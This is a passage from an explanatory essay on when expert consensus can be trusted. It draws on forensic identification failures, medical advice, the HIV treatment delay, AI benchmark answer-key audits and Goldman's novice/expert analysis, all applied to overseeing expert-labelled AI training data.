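FBI examiners told the Inspector General's office that second examiners very rarely declined to verify a match. The unit had made thousands of identifications, but its head had not had to settle such a dispute since 2001. The low rate of disagreement could mean that first examiners were careful because they knew somebody would check their work, or that the check caught almost none of their errors. The laboratory could have tested which explanation was right by planting some wrong matches among the real ones.

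The same problem arises when one expert writes a reference answer and another approves it, as with the doctors' answers to Bangladeshi patients. An overseer can have the second expert answer the question before seeing the first answer. If the second expert needs the first answer for comparison, they can at least record some observations before seeing it. The Inspector General's office recommended that fingerprint examiners write down what they see in a crime-scene print before looking at a suspect's.

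Two other features of the case apply to labelling. FBI examiners seldom used the verdict "inconclusive" when both prints were clear enough to compare, and the office thought this could push an examiner towards a match after a terrible crime. A form that offers only "safe" and "unsafe" puts similar pressure on a doctor who can't tell. The two examiners who ran out of time had noticed real problems. If raters may skip items, the overseer should record who skipped which items and ask why, because a label may be unanimous only because the raters with doubts left it blank.

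### Hair under the microscope

For decades, FBI examiners compared hairs from crime scenes with suspects' hairs under a microscope and told juries what a resemblance meant. *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues, 2023) describes the FBI's later review of this testimony. By 2015 the review had found erroneous statements in 257 (96%) of 268 cases in which hair evidence counted against the defendant. By 2018 it had found them in 93% of 484 cases. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI admits it gave flawed hair-analysis testimony in hundreds of trials* (2015), 26 of the 28 examiners had overstated matches in ways that favoured prosecutors.

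The review counted three kinds of error: claiming that a hair came from a particular person, giving a probability without any basis, and citing long experience as proof of being right. These are overstatements, so an examiner who swore that a hair was the defendant's made an error by this standard even if the hair did come from the defendant.

A 2002 study by Max Houck and Bruce Budowle is a better guide to false matches. They compared the FBI's microscope work with DNA tests, which ruled out nine of the 80 matches examiners had made between a hair and a person. The type of DNA they used can't identify one individual, so some of the other 71 matches may also have been wrong. Still, an error rate somewhat over a tenth is far lower than 96%.

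The examiners had learned to testify this way together. The FBI laboratory had no written standards for explaining hair results in court until 2012, according to *DOJ, FBI acknowledge flawed testimony from unit* (2015). It also taught several hundred state and local examiners in two-week courses that used some of the same flawed language. Cole and colleagues report that erroneous statements were 86% more common in FBI examiners' testimony than in their written reports, and suspect that pressure to convict caused the difference. Expert raters don't face a jury, so that pressure has little bearing on labelling.

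This agreement deserved little trust under Miller's conditions. The examiners used the same terms, but they worked for the same laboratory, usually on the same side of a trial, and had no body of tests showing how often two people's hairs look alike.

Correction was slow even after DNA testing had exposed the problem. In *Microscopic Hair Comparisons* (2010), the legal scholar Paul Giannelli notes that a 1996 Justice Department report on the first 28 convicts cleared by DNA highlighted the role of hair analysis. A Canadian inquiry raised the issue in 1998, and in 2009 the National Academy of Sciences called testimony linking hairs to particular defendants "highly unreliable". The US government began its review in 2012 and announced the main findings in 2015, 19 years after the Justice Department report.

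Careful wording did not solve the problem either. Cole and colleagues studied people convicted partly on hair evidence and later exonerated. In 61% of the cases with state or local examiners, the testimony met the FBI's standards, often because the examiner had said only that a hair was "similar" to the defendant's or "consistent with" it. Such statements may be true and still mislead a jury that takes them for proof. An overseer would make a similar mistake by recording an answer as "correct" when doctors had marked it "acceptable" to mean only that they noticed nothing wrong.

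### Babies on their fronts

For much of the twentieth century, doctors and childcare books advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. One common reason was that a baby on its back might choke on vomit. In 2005 Ruth Gilbert and colleagues reviewed the history of this advice, found it in books from 1943 to 1988, and concluded that it rested on untested theories.

Gilbert and colleagues combined the studies that existed at different dates. The studies available by 1970 suggested that babies who slept on their fronts had about three times the odds of sudden unexplained death as babies who slept on their backs. Britain did not begin its national campaign for back sleeping until 1991, and such deaths fell by more than half within a few years. The researchers estimate that a proper review of the evidence in 1970 might have prevented over 10,000 deaths in Britain and at least 50,000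 across Europe, the United States and Australasia.

The danger was less obvious in 1970 than it is now. Researchers did not yet routinely combine studies in this way, and sleeping position was one of many suspected causes. The combined estimate was also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 7.47 times the odds. But anyone could have noticed that nobody had tested the theory about choking. That would have justified withholding a label that called sleeping on the front safer, though perhaps not confidently labeling it more dangerous.

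Expert raters can make the same kind of mistake today, because they also learn from textbooks and guidelines. If a chatbot had existed in 1980 and told parents to lay babies on their backs, a panel of paediatricians might well have marked the advice dangerous. Recruiting doctors from several countries would have helped little if they had all learned the same theory. Miller's condition about evidence is more useful here than the one about diversity, because it concerns how many separate tests support the experts' judgment.

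### A correct consensus that a government rejected

An overseer who remembers only cases like these may reject too many agreed judgments. Miller cites the view that HIV causes AIDS as a real consensus despite a few dissenters, such as the biologist Peter Duesberg. Requiring complete agreement would be unreasonable in a large group. If each of 100 scientists has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, independently of the others, at least 90 will accept it about 99% of the time, but all 100 will accept it less than 1% of the time.

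By 2000, several kinds of evidence supported this consensus. People who received infected blood had developed AIDS. A randomised trial published in 1994 had shown that the drug zidovudine cut transmission from mother to baby by about two-thirds. Combinations of drugs that attack the virus had sharply reduced AIDS deaths in rich countries. But South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, doubted that HIV was the cause and appointed an advisory panel that included Duesberg. The government restricted a drug that protects newborns, although the manufacturer had offered it free, and did not start treating patients on a large scale until 2004.

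In 2008, Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated the harm from the delay by comparing the number of people treated between 2000 and 2005 with the number the country could feasibly have treated. They concluded that the delay led to more than 330,000 deaths and that 35,000 babies were born with infections that treatment would have prevented. Together, these people lost at least 3.8 million years of life. The estimate depends on how fast a treatment programme could have grown, but neighbouring Botswana and Namibia had expanded theirs much faster.

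Mbeki's supporters could point to some of the same warning signs as in the ulcer case. Drug companies profited from the accepted view, and mainstream scientists shut out the dissenters. But the evidence was different, because it included trials in which treating HIV changed what happened to patients. An overseer who finds a conflict of interest or an ignored dissenter has a reason to look for such evidence, and should keep the experts' label if that evidence exists.

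Rejecting the consensus also left patients without treatment. Withholding a label usually does far less harm than withholding a drug, but it isn't always safe. For example, if labels would have taught a chatbot to send people with chest pain to hospital, discarding them means the chatbot doesn't get that training.

### Which warnings were visible in time

The table separates what people could have known before the correction from what became clear only afterwards, because the outcomes can easily seem obvious in hindsight.

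| Case | Visible beforehand | Clear only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Mayfield's fingerprint** | Part of the print did not fit; the Spanish police disagreed | Another man's finger fitted better; five of the matching points were not real |
| **Hair comparison** | No written standards for testimony; people cleared by DNA | Nearly every FBI examiner had overstated matches |
| **Front sleeping** | Nobody had tested the choking theory; early studies suggested harm | How many deaths a change of advice would prevent |
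| **HIV treatment** | Trials showed that the drugs worked | How many people died because of the delay |

The part of the print that did not fit looks more damning in hindsight than it was. The FBI's examiners also saw a few differences between the Madrid print and Daoud's, and Daoud was the right man. If they had rejected a match over any difference, they would have rejected him too. The negative result from Spain was a better warning because it came from people who had reached their own conclusion, and the FBI could have asked for their reasons the same day.

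In all three mistaken cases, the agreed view depended on a step that nobody had adequately tested: that a second touch explained the mismatch, that similar hairs were rare, or that babies on their backs would choke. An overseer can ask raters which step in their reasoning they can least support, even without knowing whether that step is false. But this pattern comes from a few cases whose outcomes are already known. Many correct expert judgments, which nobody writes histories of, probably depend on untested steps too.

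### Why famous failures give no error rate

A list of professions that were wrong leaves out the times they were right and the errors nobody has discovered, so it can't show how often experts who agree are wrong.

Even a complete list of known failures can overstate how often experts err. In cases where courts later exonerated the defendant, Cole and colleagues found that about seven in ten hair comparisons had linked a crime-scene hair to the defendant. The share of all innocent suspects whom examiners wrongly link to hairs can be much lower, because a false link makes a conviction more likely. Suppose examiners compare the hair of 1,000 innocent suspects and wrongly link 100 of them, or 10%, to the crime. If juries convict 21 of those 100 but only 9 of the other 900, then 21 of the 30 people wrongly convicted, or 70%, had a false link.

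The starting point matters in the real data too. The FBI began with trials in which its examiners had testified, whereas Cole and colleagues began with people who had been exonerated. Even among FBI examiners, testimony that met the FBI's standards was more common in the exoneration cases than in the FBI's own review.

Researchers may also disagree about what counts as a failure. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, found 24 exonerations in which two databases differed on whether improper forensic science had contributed. One was that of Steven Avery, a Wisconsin man convicted of rape in 1985. An analyst testified that a hair on Avery's shirt was "consistent" with the victim's, but conceded that many people's hairs are consistent with one another. One database listed the hair evidence as a cause of the wrongful conviction, and the other listed only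 a mistaken witness.

To estimate an error rate, researchers need to know the right answers and choose cases without regard to how the experts did on them. In 2011 Bradford Ulery and colleagues did this with 169 fingerprint examiners, who each compared about 100 pairs of prints. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of their judgments on prints from different people, and wrongly ruled one out in 7.5% of those on prints from the same person. A second examiner working independently would have caught every false match. The examiners were volunteers who knew they were being tested, so they may have been more careful than usual. Even so, the study is a better guide than the Mayfield case to how often fingerprint examiners are wrong, and it suggests that most of their errors are missed matches.

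## Expert-approved answer keys that failed an audit

The researchers in the fingerprint study knew which prints matched, so they could measure the examiners' errors. People who build benchmarks for AI models often have only experts' answers to work from, so they ask other experts to approve those answers. Several qualified people can therefore approve a mistake in the answer key (the benchmark's list of reference answers), and any model that answers that question correctly loses a point. Since 2025, researchers have rechecked several well-known answer keys, often with the help of AI models.

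### Approving an answer and deriving one

A mathematician can check a colleague's answer by reading the solution or by solving the problem independently. Reading is much quicker, but a reader follows the author's reasoning and can easily miss a case the author missed.

Suppose authors get 10% of hard problems wrong, and a reviewer who reads the solutions notices half of those mistakes. Out of 1,000 problems, the reviewer approves 900 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, so about 5% of the approved answers are wrong. Now suppose a second mathematician, who is also wrong 10% of the time, solves every problem independently, and the benchmark includes only the answers that match. Both are right on 810 problems and both are wrong on 10. If the answers are large numbers, two wrong answers will seldom match. If they match one time in ten, the benchmark includes one wrong answer out of 811, or about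 0.1%.

Solving every problem twice and then sorting out 189 disagreements takes a lot of work. The method also works less well on yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers always match, so 10 of the 820 answers kept would be wrong.

### FrontierMath's second reviewers

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from more than 60 mathematicians. Most take a specialist hours or days to solve. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. Epoch AI also arranged second reviews of a random sample of the problems, and these reviews found errors in about 1 in 20.

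In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. A human review followed. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the result, published on 12 June:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
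|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tiers 1–3** | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| **Tier 4 (the hardest)** | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| **Total** | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The second reviewers checked a random sample, so they didn't just happen to get the easy problems. The gap between 5% and 42% may be partly because the 2024 figure covers an early version of the benchmark, before Epoch AI added Tier 4. Epoch AI may also have corrected wording in 2026 that a reviewer in 2024 would have let pass, although its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". If 42% of the problems in the 2024 sample were also faulty, the second reviewers noticed about one fault in eight. The 2024 announcement doesn't specify whether these reviewers solved the problems themselves or read the existing solutions.

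Sometimes the mistake is in the question rather than the answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one public problem was worded incorrectly, and several models had been correctly answering it as written. The author and reviewers presumably knew what the problem was supposed to ask, which would have made the mistake hard for them to see.

After the corrections, every model's score rose, but the rankings stayed much the same. The errors had therefore distorted estimates of the models' mathematical ability more than comparisons between the models.

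### Why hard benchmarks collect wrong answers

Developers often keep only the questions that current models fail, because a benchmark that every model passes can't be used to compare them. This also tends to keep questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong, and better models answer correctly more often.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong reference answer. If models solve 70% of the 950 sound questions, they fail the other 285. They also "fail" the 50 faulty ones. A benchmark made of the failed questions then has 335 questions, of which 15% have wrong answers. The table repeats the calculation for other models:

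| Sound questions that models solve | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Share of the benchmark that is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 70% | 285 | 50 | 15% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 98% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

The experts are equally careful in every row. The calculation assumes that no model ever matches a wrong reference answer. This is slightly too pessimistic, because a model may repeat the author's mistake or have seen that answer in training.

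Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions from specialists in many subjects, required contributors to show that leading models got their questions wrong. Expert reviewers then assessed the questions, but they did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, reported that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It blamed the incentive to write questions that models would fail.

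One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The reference answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which people have made only about five atoms. FutureHouse objected that chemists expect oganesson to be a solid, that some doubt it would behave as a noble gas, and that geochemists don't count it as part of the Earth.

The benchmark's creators then checked a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and found that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers, or 25% if one reviewer's dissent was enough to count against an answer. Part of the dispute is therefore about how much dissent makes an answer wrong. Even 18% is too high for a benchmark that developers use to compare models whose scores differ by a few points.

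### Solutions that contradict their answers

Each question in Humanity's Last Exam comes with a written solution, so an auditor can look for a mismatch without solving the problem. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) discusses a clear example, a question about the apparent angles between four stars. The question asks for one minus the cosine of one angle, divided by one minus the cosine of another. The reference answer was −√2. The written solution had the right algebra but an arithmetic error in its last line, and the correct value is 2 − √2. A cosine is never greater than 1, so neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative, and an overseer who remembers school trigonometry could have rejected the negative answer without knowing any physics.

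Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, used such mismatches as one signal in an audit of the whole benchmark:

1. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the solution separately.
2. Several AI models attempted each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the reference answer.
3. The team's own experts weighed this evidence and accepted a question only if they found no problem in either the question or the answer.
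4. For faulty questions that looked repairable, two groups of experts proposed corrections independently, and the team's experts chose between them or combined them.

The team accepted 668 questions as they stood and repaired 1,143. It marked the other 689 as uncertain and noted what kind of specialist could settle each one.

These figures don't mean that 73% of the reference answers were wrong, because the repaired group includes questions with a sound answer but a bad solution, and some whose only fault was garbled notation. About half of the questions that did not pass the first three steps had valid reference answers. In physics, engineering and the humanities, most of the doubtful answers were uncertain rather than wrong.

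On the text-only questions whose wording or answer the team changed, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52%. Over the whole text-only benchmark, it rose from 33% to 43%. Most of this gain probably comes from better answers in the key. But models helped find the faults and suggest repairs, so any errors the experts accepted from them would also have raised the scores.

*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in OpenExempt, a benchmark about the property that people can keep in bankruptcy. The final reference answer protects all $8,200 of a car's value, but an intermediate answer gives a lower maximum for the same car. Either figure could be wrong, and the auditors did not decide between them. In a second benchmark, about income tax, they could identify the error. Under the instructions given to the models, a certain amount could not fall below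 zero, but the program that produced the reference answers did not apply this rule. Applying it changed 27 of 300 answers. An overseer can identify these errors without taking a view on tax law, because the answers contradict the benchmark's own instructions.

### Three approvals for an unfair test

Programming benchmarks usually use automatic tests instead of a reference answer. SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from one of 12 open-source projects, and the model changes the code to fix the bug. The fix counts as correct if it passes tests that the model can't see. The projects' programmers wrote those tests to check one particular fix, so a different fix that works just as well may fail them.

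OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove problems with vague wording or unfair tests from SWE-bench. The company hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 problems. Three developers rated each problem separately, and one serious objection was enough to remove it, a much stricter standard than majority vote. The screening removed 68% of the problems, and 500 of the remaining problems became SWE-bench Verified.

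OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company re-examined the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any that an engineer flagged.

| Finding | Problems | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details of one particular fix | 49 | 35.5% |
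| Tests check features that the description leaves out | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other serious faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| No serious fault | 56 | 40.6% |

In one problem, the tests require a function named "get_annotation", but that name doesn't appear in the description. A programmer who fixes the bug but gives the function a different name fails the tests.

Three developers could miss this because a reviewer has to imagine correct solutions that nobody has written yet to notice that a test is too strict, and the developers were not necessarily familiar with the projects. A model's failed attempt makes the fault much easier to spot, because the attempt may be a working fix that fails the tests.

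The 82 faulty problems make up 59.4% of the 138 audited, but that rate doesn't apply to all 500. OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are one reason a model keeps failing. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%.

The true rate could be higher, because a model can pass unfair tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software. Some of the fixes were in the models' training data, so the models could meet requirements that the problem descriptions left out.

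OpenAI advised developers to switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. An automatic filter flagged 286 of its 731 tasks, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents investigated those, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks broken. Separately, five engineers examined each flagged task and formed their own view before they saw the AI analysis. They judged 249 broken, about a third of the benchmark. OpenAI withdrew its advice. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole benchmark, which estimated that 15–24% of tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's count is higher partly because it includes tasks with tests so lax that an incomplete fix can pass.

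### Physics questions that the model had answered correctly

Ansari and colleagues, most of them at Yale, audited six physics benchmarks. For four of these they began with 502 questions and had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, attempt each one up to five times or only once, depending on the benchmark. The graders accepted an answer to 252 questions and rejected the model's answers to the other 250. Physics doctoral students then worked out who was at fault in the rejected cases:

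| Benchmark | Rejected | Faulty question or reference answer | Grading error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Humanity's Last Exam (physics)** | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| **PHYBench** | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| **PRISM-Physics** | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| **UGPhysics** | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

By this count, only 5% of the apparent failures were the model's own errors. In the grading errors, the reference answer was right, but the software rejected the same answer written in another form. PHYBench's grader, for example, gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18. Other questions had no right answer. One offered three choices for the time an electron took to reach a detector, but gave neither the distance nor the speed.

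The students' judgments may also be biased, because they saw the model's answer and a preliminary AI-written review before they decided, and people tend to move towards such suggestions. Two students reviewed 196 of the questions and chose the same category for 71% of them. Most of their disagreements were about whether to blame the benchmark or the grader, so neither student blamed the model. But in 22 cases only one student blamed the model, while both blamed it in at most 12, so they often disagreed about which answers the model had got wrong. Even if the model was at fault in all 22 disputed cases as well as the 12 in the table, it would be to blame for under 14% of the rejections, so the main finding holds unless the AI reviews misled both students in the same direction.

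For the other two benchmarks, specialists examined questions whether or not the model had answered them correctly. CMT-Benchmark has 50 questions on the physics of solids and liquids, all written by experts in the field. Reviewers had to outline their own approach before they read the reference solution. They found faults in 30 of the questions and could repair 29 of those.

The reference answers for the sixth benchmark, CritPt, are secret, so reviewers derived their own for 56 of its 70 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% against these answers with the questions unrepaired, compared with an official score of 32% on all 70. Ansari and colleagues think most of this gap comes from faulty grading. That may be right, but the reviewers were allowed to use AI tools, and a reviewer who relied on a model may have copied its mistakes. Until someone compares the two sets of answers, nobody can tell how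 many official answers are wrong.

The opposite approach is to write new problems and not filter them. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for 50 unpublished research problems with answers that are hard to guess, and kept problems that models could solve. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched 98% of the final answers. Because the answers are hard to guess, each match is also good evidence that the physicist's answer is correct, although some of the physicists had used AI to help solve their problems. Chandra and colleagues still had to change the answer key to accept more than one answer to two questions that left a convention open.

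### When models agree against the reference answer

AI models can now derive answers to difficult problems in minutes, which makes them useful for auditing answer keys. If three strong models give the same answer and it differs from the reference answer, either the reference answer is wrong or the models made the same mistake.

Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong, and that all three models give the right answer to 80% of questions. They will then agree against 40 of the 50 wrong reference answers. They will also agree against some correct ones, depending on how often they share a mistake:

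| Questions on which all three models make the same mistake | Wrong reference answers flagged | Correct reference answers flagged | Chance that a flagged answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40 | 1 | 98% |
| 1% | 40 | 10 | 81% |
| 5% | 40 | 48 | 46% |

(The table leaves out the few questions on which the models share a mistake and the reference answer is wrong as well.)

So the models' agreement may be nearly conclusive or no better than a coin toss, even though the models are equally good in every row. Models do share errors, and the nine that Kohli tested were together only about as informative as two independent judges.

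Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, found the same problem in newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model classified 100 extracts from mathematics tutoring sessions by which of five reasons explained the pupil's mistake, or as having too little information to tell. Two researchers had labelled the same extracts and settled their differences by discussion. The models agreed with one another much more closely (kappa between 0.76 and 0.78) than with the researchers (0.52 to 0.60). A majority vote of the three models agreed with the researchers no more closely than the best single model did (0.57).

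Whatever the researchers' label was, the models' most common mistake was to decide that the pupil had misunderstood the underlying idea. In one extract, the recording cut out before the pupil finished a division. The researchers concluded that nobody could tell what had gone wrong, but all three models diagnosed a misunderstanding. An overseer who relied on the models' agreement would have replaced a sensible label with an unfounded one.

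The researchers' labels may also contain errors, since the two researchers disagreed on 29 of the 100 extracts before their discussion. The task also makes shared mistakes easy, because it has only six possible labels and requires interpretation. Three models are much less likely to agree by accident on a twelve-digit number, so their agreement on an answer that differs from FrontierMath's deserves more weight than their agreement about a pupil's state of mind.

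Repeated attempts by one model can all misread a question in the same way. Ansari and colleagues describe a problem that asked for the sum of three quantities. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found that these were 48, 16 and 128, but in all four attempts it added 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128 instead. An auditor who ran the model four times and trusted its consistency would have rejected a correct reference answer. Because one model's repeated attempts are less independent than a panel's judgments, an auditor should use different models and read the reasoning behind both their answers and the reference answer before deciding that the reference is wrong.

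### Audits that can only raise scores

An audit that covers only the questions a model failed can't lower the model's score. If the reviewers decide that a reference answer was wrong, they either give the model a point or drop the question from the total. They don't check the questions where the model got a point for matching a wrong answer.

The physics part of Humanity's Last Exam shows how strong this effect can be. In the run that Ansari and colleagues used to choose questions for review, GPT-5.6 Sol got 104 of 202 questions right (51%). The reviewers then removed 86 of the 98 questions it had failed. That left 116 questions, of which the model had already solved 104 (90%). Its score would have risen to the same 90% if the reviewers had picked the 86 questions at random from its failures. The higher score is therefore no evidence that the reviewers were right, and the case for the new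 figure depends entirely on their judgments of the 86 questions.

Ansari and colleagues reply that the model had often answered the removed questions correctly. They also tested other models, whose scores rose too, but this could also happen if all the models found the removed questions hard. CMT-Benchmark gives better evidence because the reviewers repaired nearly every faulty question instead of removing it. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 61% to 87% on almost the same set of questions.

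Choosing which questions to audit based on one model's failures also biases comparisons in that model's favor. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6 Sol was well behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro before the audit and narrowly ahead of both afterwards. Better grading probably explains most of that change, but the reviewers also removed 13 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol failed and none that only the other two failed.

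Corrections to the grading can be one-sided in the same way. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a grader for questions about a collection of documents, which rejected correct answers if their wording was not on its list. Adding accepted wordings changed 46 marks, all from wrong to right. As the paper points out, a longer list can only change marks in that direction. Each new wording may also make the grader accept a wrong answer.

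Repairs can also introduce errors. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) report in *Auditing the Audit* that while fixing a fault in their own tests of safety benchmarks, they introduced another that made some measured effects exactly zero. They noticed only because they inspected the raw model outputs after the repair. A corrected answer key needs the same checks as the original, ideally by someone who did not make the corrections.

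To find errors in both directions, an overseer can mix a random sample of passed questions in with the failed ones and hide from the reviewers which are which. Suppose Ansari and colleagues had added a random 60 of the 252 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol passed. If the reviewers had found nothing wrong with those 60, then by the rule for planted errors, probably fewer than 5% of the passed questions would be faulty. If they had judged a third of the 60 faulty, either the answer keys had more errors than the audit suggests or the reviewers were too quick to find fault.

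## When an overseer is entitled to overrule

An auditor can sometimes settle a dispute about an answer key by redoing the calculation. An overseer reviewing three doctors' labels usually can't check them this way, and knows less medicine than any of the doctors. Someone who can't tell whether a baby may drink water seems badly placed to overrule doctors who can. But an overseer who always defers will pass on every mistake the doctors share.

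### How a novice can judge experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice should choose between two experts who disagree. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is bound to be blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replied that a novice who lacks those reasons may still have good grounds for thinking that one expert's are better than the other's. He listed five sources of evidence:

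- the arguments that the experts give
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- other people's assessments of the experts, including degrees and licences
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

An expert's arguments are of limited help to a novice because most of their steps are what Goldman calls *esoteric*, meaning the novice can't tell whether they are true. A novice may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none. Goldman takes this as a sign of greater expertise, though he warns that quick, smooth replies may only come from practice in debating. A unanimous panel gives the overseer even less to go on, since nobody on it is raising objections.

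The number of experts who agree matters only if their opinions are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with a ratio. A second expert's agreement adds support only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong:

P(second agrees | first is right) / P(second agrees | first is wrong) > 1

Suppose safe and unsafe answers are equally common and the first doctor is right 80% of the time, so the odds that this doctor's label is right are 4 to 1. The ratio multiplies those odds:

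| Second doctor | Agrees if first is right | Agrees if first is wrong | Odds after both agree | Chance the label is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges independently, right 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Reads the first doctor's reasons and looks for faults | 95% | 50% | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| Usually repeats the first doctor's verdict | 90% | 90% | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Goldman calls someone like the last doctor a "non-discriminating reflector". However many such doctors agree with the first, their agreement adds nothing.

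Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias across a whole discipline is much harder for an outsider to detect, and Goldman offers no simple way to do it.

He thinks track records may be the best evidence. A novice can check them without knowing the right answers in advance, because a statement that only experts can assess now may be one that anyone can check later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. A novice who sees someone make many such predictions correctly can infer, without learning any astronomy, that the person knows something. Overseers can collect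 the same kind of evidence from outcome data or from planted items with known answers.

Goldman adds that if experts with good track records train other people, a novice can reasonably extend some trust to the trainees. Most overseers choose raters this way, by hiring people with medical degrees. But trainees can inherit their teachers' mistakes as well as their knowledge.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic. It accepts that novices have little hope of judging the issue themselves, and it also doubts that Goldman's approach of judging the people who testify will reliably take a novice from doubt to a better justified judgment. This is a serious problem for a juror who has to decide between two witnesses, but less so for an overseer, who can withhold a label while still in doubt.

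### Evidence about how the raters reached their verdict

Judging whether an answer is safe takes medical knowledge, but an overseer without medical training can still check how the doctors reached their verdicts. The overseer can use the labelling software's logs to check whether two of the doctors saw the first one's verdict before they gave their own. The overseer can also find out whether every rater saw the same AI suggestion, whether the form let them answer "can't tell", and whether the company paid them to match one another. Checking whether a verdict contradicts another label, or the rater's own comment, usually takes little more than careful reading.

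Such evidence can greatly change how much a label should be trusted. If three doctors judge independently and each is right 80% of the time, the odds that their unanimous label is right are 64 to 1. Suppose the overseer then finds from the logs that the second and third doctors copied the first. The odds fall to 4 to 1, and the chance that the label is wrong rises from 1.5% to 20%. The overseer has learned nothing about babies or water, but now has a good reason to doubt the label. Reversing it would still be foolish, because it is four times as likely to be right as wrong.

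Evidence about how raters reached a label therefore tends to weaken the case for that label without supporting a different one. To reverse a label, an overseer normally needs evidence about the subject matter. A non-expert can sometimes obtain this, for example by calculating how likely it is that a patient who tests positive has the condition. Looking up a guideline is riskier, because the overseer may not know that it has an exception for the child in question.

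Overseers can also misread low agreement among raters. Harvey and colleagues describe 2025 research by Zhang and others, which found that managers of labelling projects often treated every case of low agreement as the raters' mistake. The managers rejected the work of large numbers of people and refused to pay them. But when disagreement is that widespread, the more likely cause is an unclear instruction or an item with too little information, and new raters would have had the same trouble.

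### The case against overruling

In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl described a formula that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a given night. Someone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. Meehl's "broken leg" now stands for any fact that justifies an exception to a method that usually works.

In a 1989 review, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who can overrule a statistical prediction find too many exceptions and make more wrong changes than right ones. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found much the same among judges who decide on bail with an algorithm's advice. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most did no better than chance.

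The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues have suggestive evidence that these judges did better because they were more likely to use relevant information the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to striking events.

Some groups override recommendations well. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) studied the staff of a child maltreatment hotline, who used a computed risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A system fault made some of the scores they saw wrong, and the staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation in those cases. Presumably they noticed that the score didn't fit what they knew about the family.

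All of these people were overruling a formula, whereas an overseer overrules people. Doctors can notice a broken leg that a formula leaves out, so an overseer who thinks that three doctors have missed an obvious medical fact is probably mistaken. Suppose three palliative care specialists approve an answer that advises a dying patient's family not to call an ambulance. An engineer who reads it may be horrified and want the label withheld, but reacting to striking cases in this way was typical of the less accurate judges. Doctors are much less likely to know that the software hid part of a question from all of them, and in that case the overseer may well have a decisive fact that they lack.

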